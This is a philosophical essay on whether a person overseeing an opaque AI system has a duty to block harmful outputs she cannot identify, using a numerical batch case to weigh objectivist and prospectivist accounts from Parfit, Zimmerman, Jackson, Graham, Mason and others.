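# Fact-relative and evidence-relative duties of people who oversee opaque AI systems

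## The overseer's problem and the senses of "ought"

Human oversight of AI means that a person, the overseer, watches an AI system while it runs and has the power to stop what it does. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes it a central safeguard for high-risk systems, and most major AI governance frameworks treat it as indispensable, as Baum, Kiener and colleagues note in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). The overseer can pass, block or refer to someone else any output of the system, including an action it proposes to take. She is instructed to let good outputs through and stop harmful ones. A system is opaque when its overseer cannot tell, from what it shows, which of its outputs are harmful. Whether the overseer of an opaque system still has a duty to stop the harmful outputs depends on two older disputes in moral philosophy. One is whether a person's duties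 depend on the facts of her situation or on her evidence about those facts. The other is whether anyone can have a duty that she has no way of knowing about.

A small numerical example, the batch case, makes the question exact. A system produces 100 outputs. The overseer knows that exactly two are harmful, but nothing she can see makes one output more suspect than another. She must pass or block each output before any consequences appear. Passing a good output is worth +1, passing a harmful one is worth −100, and blocking any output is worth 0. Some versions of the case add a full check, which finds every harmful output but reduces the total value by 0.3 per output. Without the check, she cannot find out which two are harmful, however hard she tries.

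The exact count is an idealisation, but the rest of the case has counterparts in practice. An organisation can learn from complaints and audits roughly how often a system does damage without learning to recognise a damaging output in advance. Close review may also take more time than it is worth. Baum and colleagues describe a research-group lead whose AI agent sorts and answers dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. If she approved each action, she would lose the benefit of having the agent, and if she looked only at overall patterns, she would miss much of what matters to her. An overseer also cannot simply rely on reading the system's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, reports that the model's monitorability, roughly how far its visible reasoning lets an observer detect misbehaviour, is lower than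 that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding rests largely on adversarial tests.

### Duty and blame

Suppose the overseer passes output 17 and it does harm. Her employer may ask whether she ought to have blocked it and whether she is to blame for passing it. The first question concerns obligation. She faced it when she reviewed the output, and an answer would have told her what to do. The second concerns how others should regard her after the harm, and whether resentment, a reprimand or an apology is appropriate.

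Baum and colleagues separate the two in their account of oversight. On their view a person who sets an agent's rules and limits before it acts is discharging a prospective obligation that comes with her role, while responsibility for what then goes wrong looks backward and has conditions of its own. ("Prospective" in that phrase is a matter of time. It has nothing to do with prospectivism, a view about evidence that comes up below.)

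Those backward-looking conditions are fairly standard. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) gives two, that the overseer contributed causally to the outcome and that she understood enough about the situation in which she was deciding. The paper also reports an experiment that shows how much a person's sense of responsibility can differ from any duty she has. In it, 274 people monitored videos of an autonomous delivery drone in ten critical situations. Each time, the screen showed six possible responses, and a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the group. In the tenth situation, the experimenters made every response end in a crash. Afterwards, participants who had had a single selectable response felt less responsible than those in the other three groups, which did not differ significantly from one another.

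Nobody in the study could have prevented the final crash. If people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do, nobody had a duty to prevent it, but how responsible participants felt still varied with the number of buttons they could press. The participants were recruits in a simulation with nothing real at stake, and the researchers measured only how responsible they felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. Still, the result is a reason not to treat guilt, or its absence, as showing whether someone had a duty.

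In the batch case, the overseer who passes a harmful output clearly meets the causal condition. Whether she meets the epistemic condition depends on how much understanding it requires, since she knows the odds and the stakes but not that this output will do harm. Even if that ignorance clears her of blame, she may still have had a duty to block the output, because people ordinarily offer excuses for duties they have failed to carry out.

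### Three senses of "ought"

In chapter 7 of *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit proposed that "wrong" has several senses, each suited to a different kind of ignorance. *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, reproduces his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if our beliefs about those facts were true. For the evidence-relative sense, we imagine that we hold the beliefs our evidence decisively supports and that these beliefs are true, and ask whether the act would then be wrong in the ordinary sense. Parfit drew the same distinctions for "ought".

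In *Living with Uncertainty*, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman adapts a case of Frank Jackson's in which the three senses of "ought" apply to different acts. Jill, a physician, must choose among three drugs for her patient John, who has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A would in fact be best for him, Jill believes that B would be, and the evidence available to her indicates that C would be. So she ought to give A in the fact-relative sense, B in the belief-relative sense and C in the evidence-relative sense.

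The same can happen to an overseer. In the fact-relative sense, she ought to block the two harmful outputs and pass all the others. If she has convinced herself that outputs 5 and 6 are the harmful ones, then in the belief-relative sense she ought to block those. In the evidence-relative sense, she ought to do whatever is best given evidence that makes every output equally suspect.

Parfit's definition does not quite deliver that last verdict, as the batch case shows. He explains each sense through "wrong in the ordinary sense", and the article in The Philosophers' Magazine criticizes him for never saying what the ordinary sense is. Suppose it is the fact-relative one. Under the definition, we then take the beliefs that the evidence supports, imagine them true, and ask what the facts would require. But the overseer correctly believes that exactly two outputs are harmful and that she cannot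 tell which. Imagining her beliefs true changes nothing, so the definition gives the fact-relative answer, which is to block only the two harmful outputs, even though she cannot identify them. Kiesewetter (2012), in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, makes this objection with Parfit's own example of trapped miners, in which the rescuers have no false beliefs and simply lack a fact. The remedy is to define a person's evidence-relative duty directly as what she ought to do given the evidence she has, including its gaps.

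The overseer has a duty to block the harmful outputs in one of the three senses and lacks it in another, and philosophers disagree about whether saying so answers her question. Parfit kept all three senses, and thought that people who used only some of them would disagree needlessly. Zimmerman replies by imagining Jill asking for advice. A well-informed friend tells her that objectively she ought to give A, subjectively B and prospectively C. This doesn't help Jill, because she can give John only one drug and wants to know which "ought" to act on. Way and Whiting, in *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance*, make the same point more generally. Someone deliberating asks a single question, what she ought to do, and whether the answer depends on the facts or on her epistemic position is a substantive matter. They add that not every philosopher accepts this.

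Another proposal keeps one sense of "ought" and varies what goes into it. We can ask what Jill ought to do given all the facts, given only her evidence, or given only her beliefs. The Philosophers' Magazine's article considers this proposal but rejects it because of the phrase "given only". A promise binds only if the person made it freely, so the promise alone can't settle what she ought to do. Similarly, whether two harmful outputs give the overseer a duty to act depends, for instance, on whether someone downstream will catch them, so an "ought" relative only to the presence of the two outputs has no clear content. This objection seems weaker against "given her evidence" than against "given only that she promised", because a person's evidence usually includes some view about such things. Still, it shows that relativising "ought" is less straightforward than it looks.

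Parfit partly answered Jill's question by writing that when we are deciding what to do, "we can ignore the fact-relative sense". Kiesewetter argues that this creates a problem for Parfit, who held that only facts provide reasons, whether or not we know them. The evidence-relative "ought" that he tells us to decide by then need not come with any reason to do what it requires, and without such a reason it is hard to see why anyone should follow it. Parfit could appeal to "apparent reasons", the reasons we would have if our beliefs were true, but he had already said that merely apparent reasons have no normative force. If an overseer should act on the evidence-relative "ought", it has to do more than describe what a misinformed person would find sensible.

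### Objectivism, prospectivism and the careless overseer

Philosophers who think that one sense of "ought" states our real obligations have to say which sense it is. Objectivism holds that moral obligation is fact-relative, so one ought to take the option that is in fact best, whether or not anyone knows which option that is. Prospectivism holds that obligation is evidence-relative, so one ought to take the option that is best in prospect. Zimmerman is its best-known defender. Prospectivism is a form of perspectivism, the view that duty depends on the agent's epistemic position, and perspectivists differ over what that position includes. Calling an option "best" does not commit anyone to judging it only by its consequences. Zimmerman means the word to also cover theories that rank acts by the rights they respect or the virtues they display.

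W. D. Ross came to accept the belief-relative view in the 1930s and credited an article by H. A. Prichard for the change. The view has few defenders now, chiefly because it excuses carelessness. On this view, an overseer who has never bothered to think about her job, and who believes without any grounds that all 100 outputs are harmless, would do her duty by passing them all. A review of Zimmerman's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a scholar so biased against a colleague that he believes he ought to write an inflammatory and inaccurate review of the colleague's book. On the belief-relative view, he is obligated to write it.

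Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, is one of the few to defend the view at length. He accepts that people with no beliefs about what is best have no moral obligations, and that Hitler's order of genocide was permissible if Hitler believed it was best. He also accepts, given some further assumptions, that an act is wrong exactly when its agent is blameworthy for it. The view gets its appeal from this link, because beliefs do seem to matter to blame. Parfit thought so too. The blog post *Parfit on Moral Concepts* (2011) goes through six imaginary doctors, and the blameworthy ones are the three who expect their treatment to kill, including the two whose patients recover. But one can accept that beliefs matter to blame and still deny that a doctor's expectations settle what she ought to prescribe. Zimmerman does this by tying obligation to the available evidence and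 blame to what the agent believed, which allows that a person can do wrong without being to blame for it.

Careless acts that turn out well are also a problem for objectivists. Ross argued that an act cannot be right unless it is reasonable to do it. Zimmerman illustrates the argument with a careless Jill, who throws a cloth over the three drugs, reaches underneath and happens to pull out the best one. In the batch case, an overseer who blocks two outputs at random and happens to block the harmful pair has done what objectivism requires. An objectivist will answer that she did the right thing but deserves criticism for how she came to do it, which is a coherent reply if duty and blame are separate. Prospectivists disagree because they think taking the gamble was itself wrong.

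### The argument against the duty

The argument that the overseer of an opaque system has no duty to block its harmful outputs is as follows.

(1) One has a duty only if one can know of it.

(2) The overseer cannot know which outputs are harmful.

(3) So the overseer has no duty to block them.

As it stands, the argument has a gap. The overseer knows that she is supposed to block harmful outputs, because her employer told her so, but she cannot know of any particular output that she has a duty to block it. The conclusion therefore follows only if her duty applies to each harmful output separately. If the two harmful outputs are 17 and 63, she has a duty to block 17 and a duty to block 63, and she cannot know that she has either. Read this way, the argument is valid, but it does not affect any duty she may have over the whole batch, such as a duty to block everything or to pay for the check.

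The premise that she cannot know which outputs are harmful is true by stipulation in the basic case. It is false in the versions with the full check, where she can find out but has not yet done so. Real cases will often be like this, and an overseer who says "I could not have known" may mean only that checking would have taken a lot of time or money.

The remaining premise, called Access or "ought implies can know", is that a duty must be knowable. Objectivists have to reject it because they hold that a fact can bind someone who has no means of discovering it. Still, the premise has strong intuitive appeal. The reviewer of Zimmerman's book asks how a person can be obligated to take the best option if she cannot possibly know which one it is.

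But prospectivists can reach the same conclusion without Access. The overseer's evidence doesn't distinguish output 17 from the 99 others, so she can't have an evidence-relative duty to block the harmful two in particular. Refuting Access would therefore not be enough to show that she has a duty to block them. One would also have to show that the facts, not her evidence, determine what she ought to do.

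## Jackson's drug case and the dispute it began

Philosophers who think that duties depend on evidence usually argue from a case about a doctor and three drugs. Frank Jackson published it in 1991 in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection*, an article about consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, quotes the case in full. Zimmerman's example is adapted from it and has the same doctor, Jill, and the same patient, John, but Jill's evidence is different. In Jackson's version, she has read the literature carefully. Drug A will very probably relieve John's complaint without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

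Jackson thought it clear that Jill should prescribe drug A, even though she knows that A is not the best drug for John. If duties depend on the facts, she ought to give him whichever of B and C is the cure, and giving him A is wrong. Few people who consider the case accept that conclusion. Donald Regan had published an example with the same structure in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), and Regan's examples changed Zimmerman's mind. Zimmerman had leaned towards the view, held by G. E. Moore and Judith Thomson, that facts a person is blamelessly ignorant of can affect whether her act is permissible.

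The case alone does not settle the dispute. Fred Feldman, an objectivist, describes a similar case and maintains that the doctor ought to give the drug that is in fact best, so Mason concludes that the example alone is not an argument. Spelman reconstructs Jackson's implicit argument as follows. Jill should prescribe drug A, and if she should, she is morally obligated to. Objective consequentialism implies that she is not, so it is false. The weak step is the inference from "should" to obligation. If a better-informed doctor later tells Jill that B was the cure, she can truly say "I should have prescribed B". Both uses of "should" sound right, so the word alone does not establish which drug she was obligated to give.

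Jackson defended his verdict by arguing that a theory of ethics must be able to guide people, and that a fact can guide a person only if it is in some way present to her mind. Mason, who is herself a prospectivist, thinks this argument fails, because prospectivism in its usual forms tells people to do what a reasonable person would do on the evidence, and many people cannot work that out. Graham, an objectivist, also rejects the argument in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*. A purely selfish person who accepts hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain affect how well off she is, can combine its verdicts about possible outcomes with a theory of rational choice to pick an option. Hedonism then helps her decide under uncertainty, although it never refers to her evidence. Graham sees no reason why an objective moral theory could not help a conscientious person in the same way.

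### Zimmerman's argument from conscientiousness

Zimmerman tries to use the case to show that objectivism is false without relying on a bare intuition. His version relabels Jackson's drugs and adds the option of no treatment. Jill's evidence shows that drug B would cure John partially and that doing nothing would leave him permanently incurable. On that evidence, drugs A and C each have an even chance of curing him completely or killing him. In fact, A would cure him and C would kill him. Zimmerman values a complete cure at 50, a partial cure at 40, permanent illness at 0 and death at −100. Drug B, called the safe drug from here on, is therefore worth 40, while A and C each have an expected value of −25 (half of 50 plus half of −100).

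Zimmerman begins by specifying which "ought" is in dispute. He proposes that overall moral obligation is what a conscientious person is asking about when she asks herself what she ought to do.

(1) A conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be overall morally wrong.

(2) A conscientious doctor in Jill's position would give the safe drug, although she knows that another drug would be better for John.

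(3) If objectivism were true and this doctor knew it, she would believe that giving the safe drug was overall wrong.

(4) So objectivism is not true.

The conclusion follows from the premises only if we assume that, if objectivism were true, a conscientious doctor could know that it was. This assumption seems modest, because an objectivist who denied it would be saying that the people who care most about morality could not know that objectivism is true.

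The third premise explains why Jill needs at least three options. Suppose she has only one drug, which may be a cure or a poison, and her only alternative is to do nothing. A conscientious doctor does nothing. If the drug would have cured John, objectivism implies that she did wrong, but she did not know this when she chose, so she did not do what she believed to be wrong. The objectivist can say that she made an excusable mistake. In Jackson's case the doctor makes no such mistake, since she knows beforehand that the safe drug is not the best one.

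According to Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, Zimmerman's case depends mainly on its first premise. That premise rules out only choosing an act in the belief that it is wrong. A conscientious person may have to act without any belief about whether her act is right, and Zimmerman allows that she may risk doing wrong.

### The Prospective View and expectable value

Zimmerman calls his own form of prospectivism the Prospective View. To a first approximation, an agent ought to perform an act if and only if it has the greatest "expectable" value of all her options. Ordinary expected value multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products:

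expected value of an act = Σ (probability of the result × value of the result)

The probabilities here are epistemic, meaning the degrees of belief that the agent's evidence warrants. Expectable value, which Zimmerman later called projected value, treats the values in the same way. Where the agent's evidence leaves it open how good or bad a result would be, the formula replaces the actual value of the result with an average of the values it might have, weighted by how strongly her evidence supports each:

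expectable value of an act = Σ (probability of the result × average of its possible values on the evidence)

This can change what the overseer in the batch case ought to do. Suppose that a harmful output is actually worth −10, but her moral evidence equally supports −10 and −190. On the true values, passing all 100 outputs has an expected value of 98 minus 20, or 78, which is better than the 68 for checking everything. On expectable value, each harmful output is worth −100, so passing everything is worth −102 and she ought to check. Zimmerman takes moral ignorance into account because a conscientious person can be as uncertain about how much something matters as about which drug is poisonous. An overseer may know that an output will reveal a stranger's address and still not know how serious that is.

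Clayton Littlejohn's critical notice of Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty* raises a problem for treating the two kinds of ignorance alike. Littlejohn imagines a father choosing between two vaccines for his daughter. Both protect her against cervical cancer, and one also protects her against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus. The father counts the extra protection as a drawback because he wants fear of infection to deter her from premarital sex. Littlejohn worries that the more defective a person's moral outlook is, the more wrongdoing the Prospective View will permit. Zimmerman can answer that the father's evidence may not support his opinions, but then he needs an account of what counts as evidence about values, which is harder to give than an account of evidence about drugs.

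Zimmerman also treats the sum as only an approximation. He allows that some prospects might be so bad that no probability, however small, offsets them, and that the evidence for two equally probable outcomes may differ in reliability.

### The batch case as a Jackson case

The overseer with 100 outputs, two of them harmful, is in Jill's position once she can pay for the full check. The table lists her main options, assuming outputs 17 and 63 are the harmful ones.

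| What the overseer does | Value in fact | Expected value on her evidence | Is it the best option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | −102 | −102 | No, and she knows it |
| Blocks everything | 0 | 0 | No, and she knows it |
| Blocks two outputs picked at random | −104, −3 or 98 | about −100 | Only if she hits the right pair |
| Checks everything and blocks the two harmful outputs | 68 | 68 | No, and she knows it |
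| Blocks 17 and 63 without checking | 98 | about −100 | Yes, but she cannot know it |

Passing everything gains 98 from the good outputs and loses 200 from the harmful ones, for a total of −102. The full check reduces the 98 by 30, leaving 68. Blocking two outputs at random has an expected value of −99.96. There are 4,950 possible pairs among the 100 outputs. Blocking the one pair that contains both harmful outputs yields 98. Blocking any of the 196 pairs that contain one harmful output yields −3, because the other harmful output gets through. Blocking any of the remaining 4,753 pairs, which contain neither, yields −104. Blocking 17 and 63 without checking has the same expected value as blocking at random, because on her evidence that pair is no more likely than any other to be the harmful one.

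The overseer knows in advance that some pair would give her 98, so she knows that checking everything is not the best thing she can do. Objectivism therefore implies that checking is wrong. A conscientious overseer would still check, and she would have a stronger reason to do so than Jill has to give the safe drug, because Jill's gamble would succeed half the time and the overseer's would succeed less often. In the version without a check, blocking everything corresponds to the safe drug, since it is worth 0 and she knows that 98 is available.

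An objectivist who chooses the safe option cannot defend it as a way to reduce her risk of doing wrong. Zimmerman makes this point about Jill, who is certain to do wrong by objectivism's standard if she gives the safe drug. An overseer who wanted the best chance of satisfying objectivism would block two outputs at random, which gives her a 1 in 4,950 chance instead of none but is almost the worst option in the table.

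### Knowingly doing a minor wrong

Peter Graham accepts that a conscientious doctor would give the safe drug but denies that this refutes objectivism. In a 2010 article, *In Defense of Objectivism about Moral Obligation*, he argued that people sometimes ought to do what they know to be wrong to avoid the risk of doing something worse. He therefore rejects Zimmerman's first premise, though he agrees with Zimmerman about what the dispute concerns. In his later book, Graham describes the conscientious person as punctiliously concerned to avoid wrongdoing. *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness* describes this concern as coming in degrees, depending on how wrong each option would be.

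The batch case can illustrate the idea with numbers. Suppose an act is wrong to the degree that its value falls short of that of the best available act, which is 98. Checking everything is then wrong to degree 30, blocking everything to degree 98 and passing everything to degree 200. Blocking two at random will most likely be wrong to degree 202. An overseer who cares more about grave wrongs than slight ones will accept the certain wrong of 30 without giving up objectivism, just as Jill will accept the slight wrong of giving John less than a complete cure.

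Graham's critics argue that if his conscientious person ever chooses differently from someone who follows the Prospective View, her choice is implausible, and if she never does, he has not offered a serious alternative. Zimmerman came to think that Graham's objectivism differed from his own view only in terminology.

The figures above support the second half of the dilemma. Measured as a shortfall, an option's expected wrongness is 98 minus its expected value. The option with the highest expected value therefore has the least expected wrongness, and the two theories rank all options identically. For the theories to differ, Graham would have to weigh wrongs in some other way. Suppose he squares them, so that grave wrongs count disproportionately. Suppose also that the overseer can run a quick check, which reduces the value by 10 instead of 30 but has a one in ten chance of missing one harmful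 output. It yields 88 if it works and −12 if it does not, for an expected value of 78, against 68 for the full check. Its possible shortfalls are 10 and 110, and their squares have an expected value of 1,300, against 900 for the full check, so someone who weighs wrongs this way would choose the full check.

This choice does not seem implausible, and many people would think it sensible to be extra careful about harm. But Zimmerman does not insist on the simple weighted sum, so he can build the same caution into what counts as prospectively best. If he does, the two views will agree again. The first half of the dilemma is therefore less secure than the second.

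The second half may not hurt Graham, though. Zimmerman argues that objectivism is false because it cannot explain what conscientious people do. But if objectivism joined to a graded concern about wrongdoing recommends exactly what the Prospective View recommends, then what conscientious people do doesn't favor either view. That is enough for Graham, who is defending objectivism against Zimmerman's objection.

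Mason thinks that Graham's position is nonetheless the worse one. "You ought to do wrong" is an odd thing to say, and she asks what Graham gains by accepting it. In her example, an agent can tell a lie or perform one of two other acts. One of those acts will cause a death and the other will do only good, but the agent does not know which is which. On Graham's view, the agent ought to lie because lying is less wrong than killing. Mason replies that a moderate deontologist, someone who believes in moral rules but lets consequences count as well, could say that a lie is less bad than a death. If degrees of wrongness are quantities that can be weighed against probabilities, they play the same role as degrees of badness. If they are only a ranking, nobody can tell how much risk of a grave wrong would justify committing a slight wrong for certain. So Mason thinks that Graham's proposal either amounts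 to her own in clumsier words or cannot be applied.

An objectivist could reply that badness and wrongness are different even when they vary together. An overseer who mistakenly approves a harmful output may have wronged the person it harms, and calling the outcome bad leaves this out. In Graham's example, someone takes your jacket home from a cloakroom with no way of knowing it isn't his. On the objectivist view, he has violated your right that he not interfere with your property, although nobody should resent him for it.

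### Does a conscientious person never choose what she believes to be wrong?

Other critics of Zimmerman's first premise leave objectivism aside. Smith starts from Zimmerman's concession that a conscientious person may risk doing wrong. Suppose Jill's evidence about ethics makes it 0.9998 probable that objectivism is true. The safe drug then has a 0.9998 chance of being the wrong one to give, and Smith thinks that a conscientious Jill would still give it, even if the probability were 0.99998. Zimmerman's argument requires that she may choose an act that is almost certainly wrong but not one that is certainly wrong, and Smith cannot see what would justify drawing a line there.

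The batch case shows the difficulty without any uncertainty about ethical theory. Suppose an overseer is an objectivist and has no full check. Considered on its own, blocking output 17 has a 98 per cent chance of being wrong, because the output is probably good. Zimmerman's premise allows this. If she blocks all 100 outputs, she is certain to have done wrong, so the premise forbids it, even though she has only taken the same precaution 100 times.

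Smith then turns Zimmerman's argument against Zimmerman's own view. Harry, a physician, can leave his patient's tremor untreated or prescribe one of two treatments. He knows that, at worst, the patient could lose the use of a foot if he does nothing, of the left hand with one treatment, or of the right hand with the other. Smith values these worst cases at −30, −110 and −160. Harry has no idea of the probabilities. A reliable senior colleague tells him that doing nothing does not maximise expectable value but does not tell him which treatment does. Smith says that a conscientious Harry would do nothing, although he believes that this is wrong on the Prospective View. By Zimmerman's reasoning, the Prospective View must then be false. We would have to replace it with a rule such as minimax, which chooses the option whose worst result is least bad, but the same argument would defeat that rule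 once someone described a doctor who lacked the information to apply it. Smith concludes that the argument cannot establish any account of obligation.

An overseer could be in Harry's position. Suppose a statistician she trusts tells her that checking everything is not prospectively best and that one of two sampling schemes would do better. She cannot work out which one, and the other would let most of the harm through. If she is sensible, she will keep checking everything.

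Littlejohn reaches a similar result with a case that doesn't involve a colleague. A doctor can give a safe drug worth 40 or choose between two others, one that cures quickly (80) and one that kills slowly (−200), without knowing which is which. His old statistics professor will tell him which drug cures if he solves a probability problem. If he gets it wrong, the professor will toss a mental coin to decide whether to tell him the truth. The doctor correctly answers 75 per cent, but he is bad at mathematics and unsure of his answer. The figures in the problem entail that answer, so on his evidence the drug the professor names has a higher expectable value than the safe one, but Littlejohn would still give the safe drug.

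Zimmerman at first replied that people ought to do what is prospectively best even if they don't know what that is. He admitted that this was unhelpful but said he had not adopted the Prospective View to be helpful. Smith answers that nobody would have any reason to propose the Prospective View if doctors were omniscient. Its attraction is that people can use it when they cannot use objectivism. In *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* (2014), Zimmerman changed the view so that only evidence a person has used affects her duties. Harry has not worked out the probabilities, so they no longer count against his choice. The change protects the argument but makes duties depend heavily on how much thinking a person has done.

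Bykvist (2018), in *Some Critical Comments on Zimmerman's Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, argues that Zimmerman should give up the premise because it leads to wrong verdicts when a person is uncertain about fundamental moral questions. Suppose an overseer is torn between two moral theories. On one, releasing a certain file is right and destroying it is monstrous, and on the other it is the reverse. On both, keeping the file locked away is slightly wrong. Locking it away is therefore certain to be wrong, but it still seems the decent thing to do. Bykvist holds that a conscientious person can rationally choose such an option.

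Mason doubts that conscientiousness can settle the dispute. A conscientious person will do what she thinks best, which favours neither objectivism nor prospectivism. Ideally, she would hope both to do what is in fact best and to act reasonably. Together, Mason's doubt and Smith's two arguments seriously weaken Zimmerman's first premise. The premise describes well how conscientious people behave when they can identify a permissible act, but if objectivism is true, they cannot identify one in Jackson's case.

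### Counting ignorance among the facts

Objectivists can also agree with Jackson that Jill ought to give the safe drug, for example by reading his verdict as a conditional duty. Littlejohn compares it with the advice he would give a student who would do best to go to law school but is determined to study philosophy. Given that she will not go to law school, she ought to choose a highly ranked philosophy programme. On this reading, Jill ought to give the safe drug given that she does not know which drug is the cure, but her unconditional duty is to give the cure. Littlejohn admits that objectivists would owe an account of such conditional duties, and Zimmerman argues that distinguishing them from unconditional duties will not help objectivists. The comparison is also imperfect, because the student could choose to go to law school, whereas Jill cannot choose to know which drug is which.

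A more ambitious reply drops the condition. It would be reckless for Jill to give John a drug that, for all she knows, will kill him, and that fact bears on what she ought to do. Facts about her own ignorance are facts like any others, so an objectivist can count them. Doctors have a duty not to treat patients recklessly, whatever they believe about that duty, and when a patient's life is at stake it outweighs the small gain from a complete cure. So, on this view, Jill ought to give the safe drug, and objectivism is true. Whether a treatment is reckless need not be a matter of opinion either, because a doctor who picks at random between two drugs of this kind is following a practice that would kill patients in many similar situations, even if it happens to cure John.

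In the batch case, the overseer therefore ought to check everything, because blocking two outputs on a guess would be reckless. But a weightier duty can override her duty not to gamble. If a delay of a few minutes would cause a disaster, she might have to act on a guess.

It is debatable whether the appeal to recklessness still counts as objectivism. Graham reserves that name for the view that an act's moral status rests entirely on facts other than those about how the world seems to the agent. He calls a view that mixes both kinds of fact "ecumenism" and puts Jackson in that group. By his definitions, the appeal to recklessness is ecumenical. The more important question is whether the duty not to be reckless can be weighed independently of expected value. To give the right verdicts, the duty has to grow stronger as the harm becomes worse or more probable, and weaker as the gain from gambling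 rises. It will then follow expected value closely, and a prospectivist may say that expected value was the explanation all along.

### Mason's argument from goodness

Mason defends prospectivism without relying on conscientiousness or guidance. She asks how the rightness of acts is related to the goodness of outcomes. On one view, which she calls "bestness fetishism", only the very best outcome is worth anything. On another, goodness itself matters, so a better outcome is worth more than a worse one even when neither is the best.

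A tennis player has three strategies. The first will win her a lot of points but not the match. Of the other two, one will win the match and one will lead to a heavy defeat, but she doesn't know which is which. She should choose one of the risky strategies, because points are worth nothing if she loses. An investment company, by contrast, wants as much money as possible, and every additional pound counts. Its directors will want software that balances likely gains against likely losses. They would be irrational to order software that always chose the investment most likely to be the most profitable.

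Mason compares morality to investment. John's well-being is what matters, and he is much better off partly cured than dead. If a theory requires an agent to promote the good, that requirement already covers what she should do when she is unsure how much good each act will bring. So the right act is the one with the best balance of prospects. Objectivists can still say that another act would have been best, but Mason thinks that also calling that act "right" adds nothing.

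The argument applies only where rightness depends at least partly on goodness. Mason accepts that a strict rule against killing doesn't help someone facing three buttons. The first will certainly kill one person. One of the other two will kill a thousand people and the other will kill nobody, but she doesn't know which is which. The rule implies only that she should kill no one, and it doesn't identify a second-best option.

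How the argument applies to an overseer depends on what her instructions are for. If they are meant to limit the damage a system does while preserving its benefits, she is like the investment company and should check everything. If her employer counts a batch as a success only when every good output goes through, every harmful one is stopped and nothing is spent on checking, she is like the tennis player and should block two outputs at random. Most employers do not think this way, and one who did would have a hard time explaining it to the people who would be harmed if she blocked any of the other 4,949 pairs.

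Objectivists can answer the investment example by saying that the directors want money and use the software's rule to pursue it under uncertainty. On this account, their goal does not change when they lack information, and the best investment is still the one that makes the most. Graham's hedonist likewise uses a theory of rational choice to pursue an objective goal. Both sides can therefore agree about how a sensible person pursues the good, but they disagree about whether "right" describes the act that would achieve the goal or the act that it is sensible to choose in pursuing it. An objectivist will resist Mason's claim that rightness is an instruction to an agent and so has to take account of her position.

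### The overseer who checks everything

An overseer who runs the full check and blocks 17 and 63 ends up with 68. An objectivist like Feldman must say that she acted wrongly and knew it at the time, because she gave up 30 that she could have kept, though he can add that nobody should blame her. Graham must also say that she knowingly acted wrongly, and that a conscientious person would have done the same. An objectivist who counts recklessness among the facts can say that she did right. A prospectivist would say that she did right and needs no excuse.

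A harder case for the prospectivist is a colleague who skips the check, blocks 17 and 63 on a hunch, and gets 98. The prospectivist must say that the colleague acted wrongly, although everyone is better off than if he had checked. But his act looks right only to someone who knows how the hunch turned out, and an employer who learned how he had chosen would not want him to choose that way again.

Spelman considers what the overseer who checked would say if she later learned which outputs were harmful. She might say that she should simply have blocked 17 and 63, but she would not say that she had violated a moral obligation by checking. Spelman takes this reluctance as evidence that she had no such obligation, and so as evidence against objectivism. The test is suggestive, but admitting to violating an obligation sounds like admitting fault. An objectivist can say that she is declining the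 blame, which he agrees she does not deserve.

Prospectivists also have something awkward to explain. On their view, the overseer has no duty to block output 17 in particular before the check, but acquires one when the check flags it, although nothing about the output has changed. She would more naturally say that she has found out which outputs she had to block. Graham relies heavily on this way of speaking, and Mason replies that people say just as readily that Jill did what she ought when she gave the safe drug.

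## Whether ignorance makes a duty impossible to fulfil

Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". On this principle, a person who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child. Ignorance can also make an act impossible, as when someone cannot log in because she has forgotten her password. If the overseer's ignorance makes it impossible for her to block the harmful outputs, the same principle implies that she has no duty to block them. This conclusion does not depend on Access, the more contested principle that a duty must be knowable.

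In *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, Vranas (2007) defends a version of "ought implies can" on which a person has an obligation to do something at a given time only if, at that time, she has both the ability and the opportunity to do it. Ability covers skills, physical capacities and knowledge. Opportunity is a situation that lets her use them, so a strong chess player has the ability but not the opportunity to beat someone who refuses to play. Vranas has fact-relative obligations in mind, so objectivists cannot dismiss the principle as being about some other "ought".

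(1) If a person has an obligation to do something, she has a reason to do it.

(2) If she has a reason to do something, doing it is one of her potential actions.

(3) If doing something is one of her potential actions, she can do it.

(4) So if she has an obligation to do something, she can do it.

Vranas treats the third premise as true by definition, so the argument depends mostly on the second. He supports the second by comparing reasons for action with reasons for belief, which concern things a person might believe. He admits that some people may find this premise more controversial than the principle it is meant to support.

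The usual objection is that the principle makes obligations too easy to escape. A student has promised a paper by 9 am but goes to the movies instead, and at 8:57 she has written nothing. It seems odd that she could cancel her obligation by making herself unable to fulfil it. Vranas replies that everyone agrees the obligation has expired by 9:01, so the dispute is only about when it expired. He thinks it expired when she became unable to fulfil it, and that new obligations usually take its place. Suppose you promised to return a friend's rare book by 9 am but have lost it abroad, and at 8:30 you can buy the only other copy, which would suit her just as well. You ought to buy it and give it to her, but you have no duty to give her the first copy as well, so that duty must already have lapsed. The student may still be at fault for going to the movies when she could have written the paper.

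Whether the principle applies to the batch case depends on exactly what the overseer cannot do. She can block any output by pressing a button, and she can stop both harmful outputs by blocking all 100. Without the full check, though, she cannot reliably block the harmful two and pass the other 98, which is what objectivism requires. She knows how to block outputs but not which ones to block, and it is not obvious whether that is a lack of ability. Vranas's account of ability offers some support for both answers. On his account, someone who has never learned chess cannot play it, even if she happens to move the pieces in ways that fit the rules, but a player can have the ability to beat an opponent who usually beats her.

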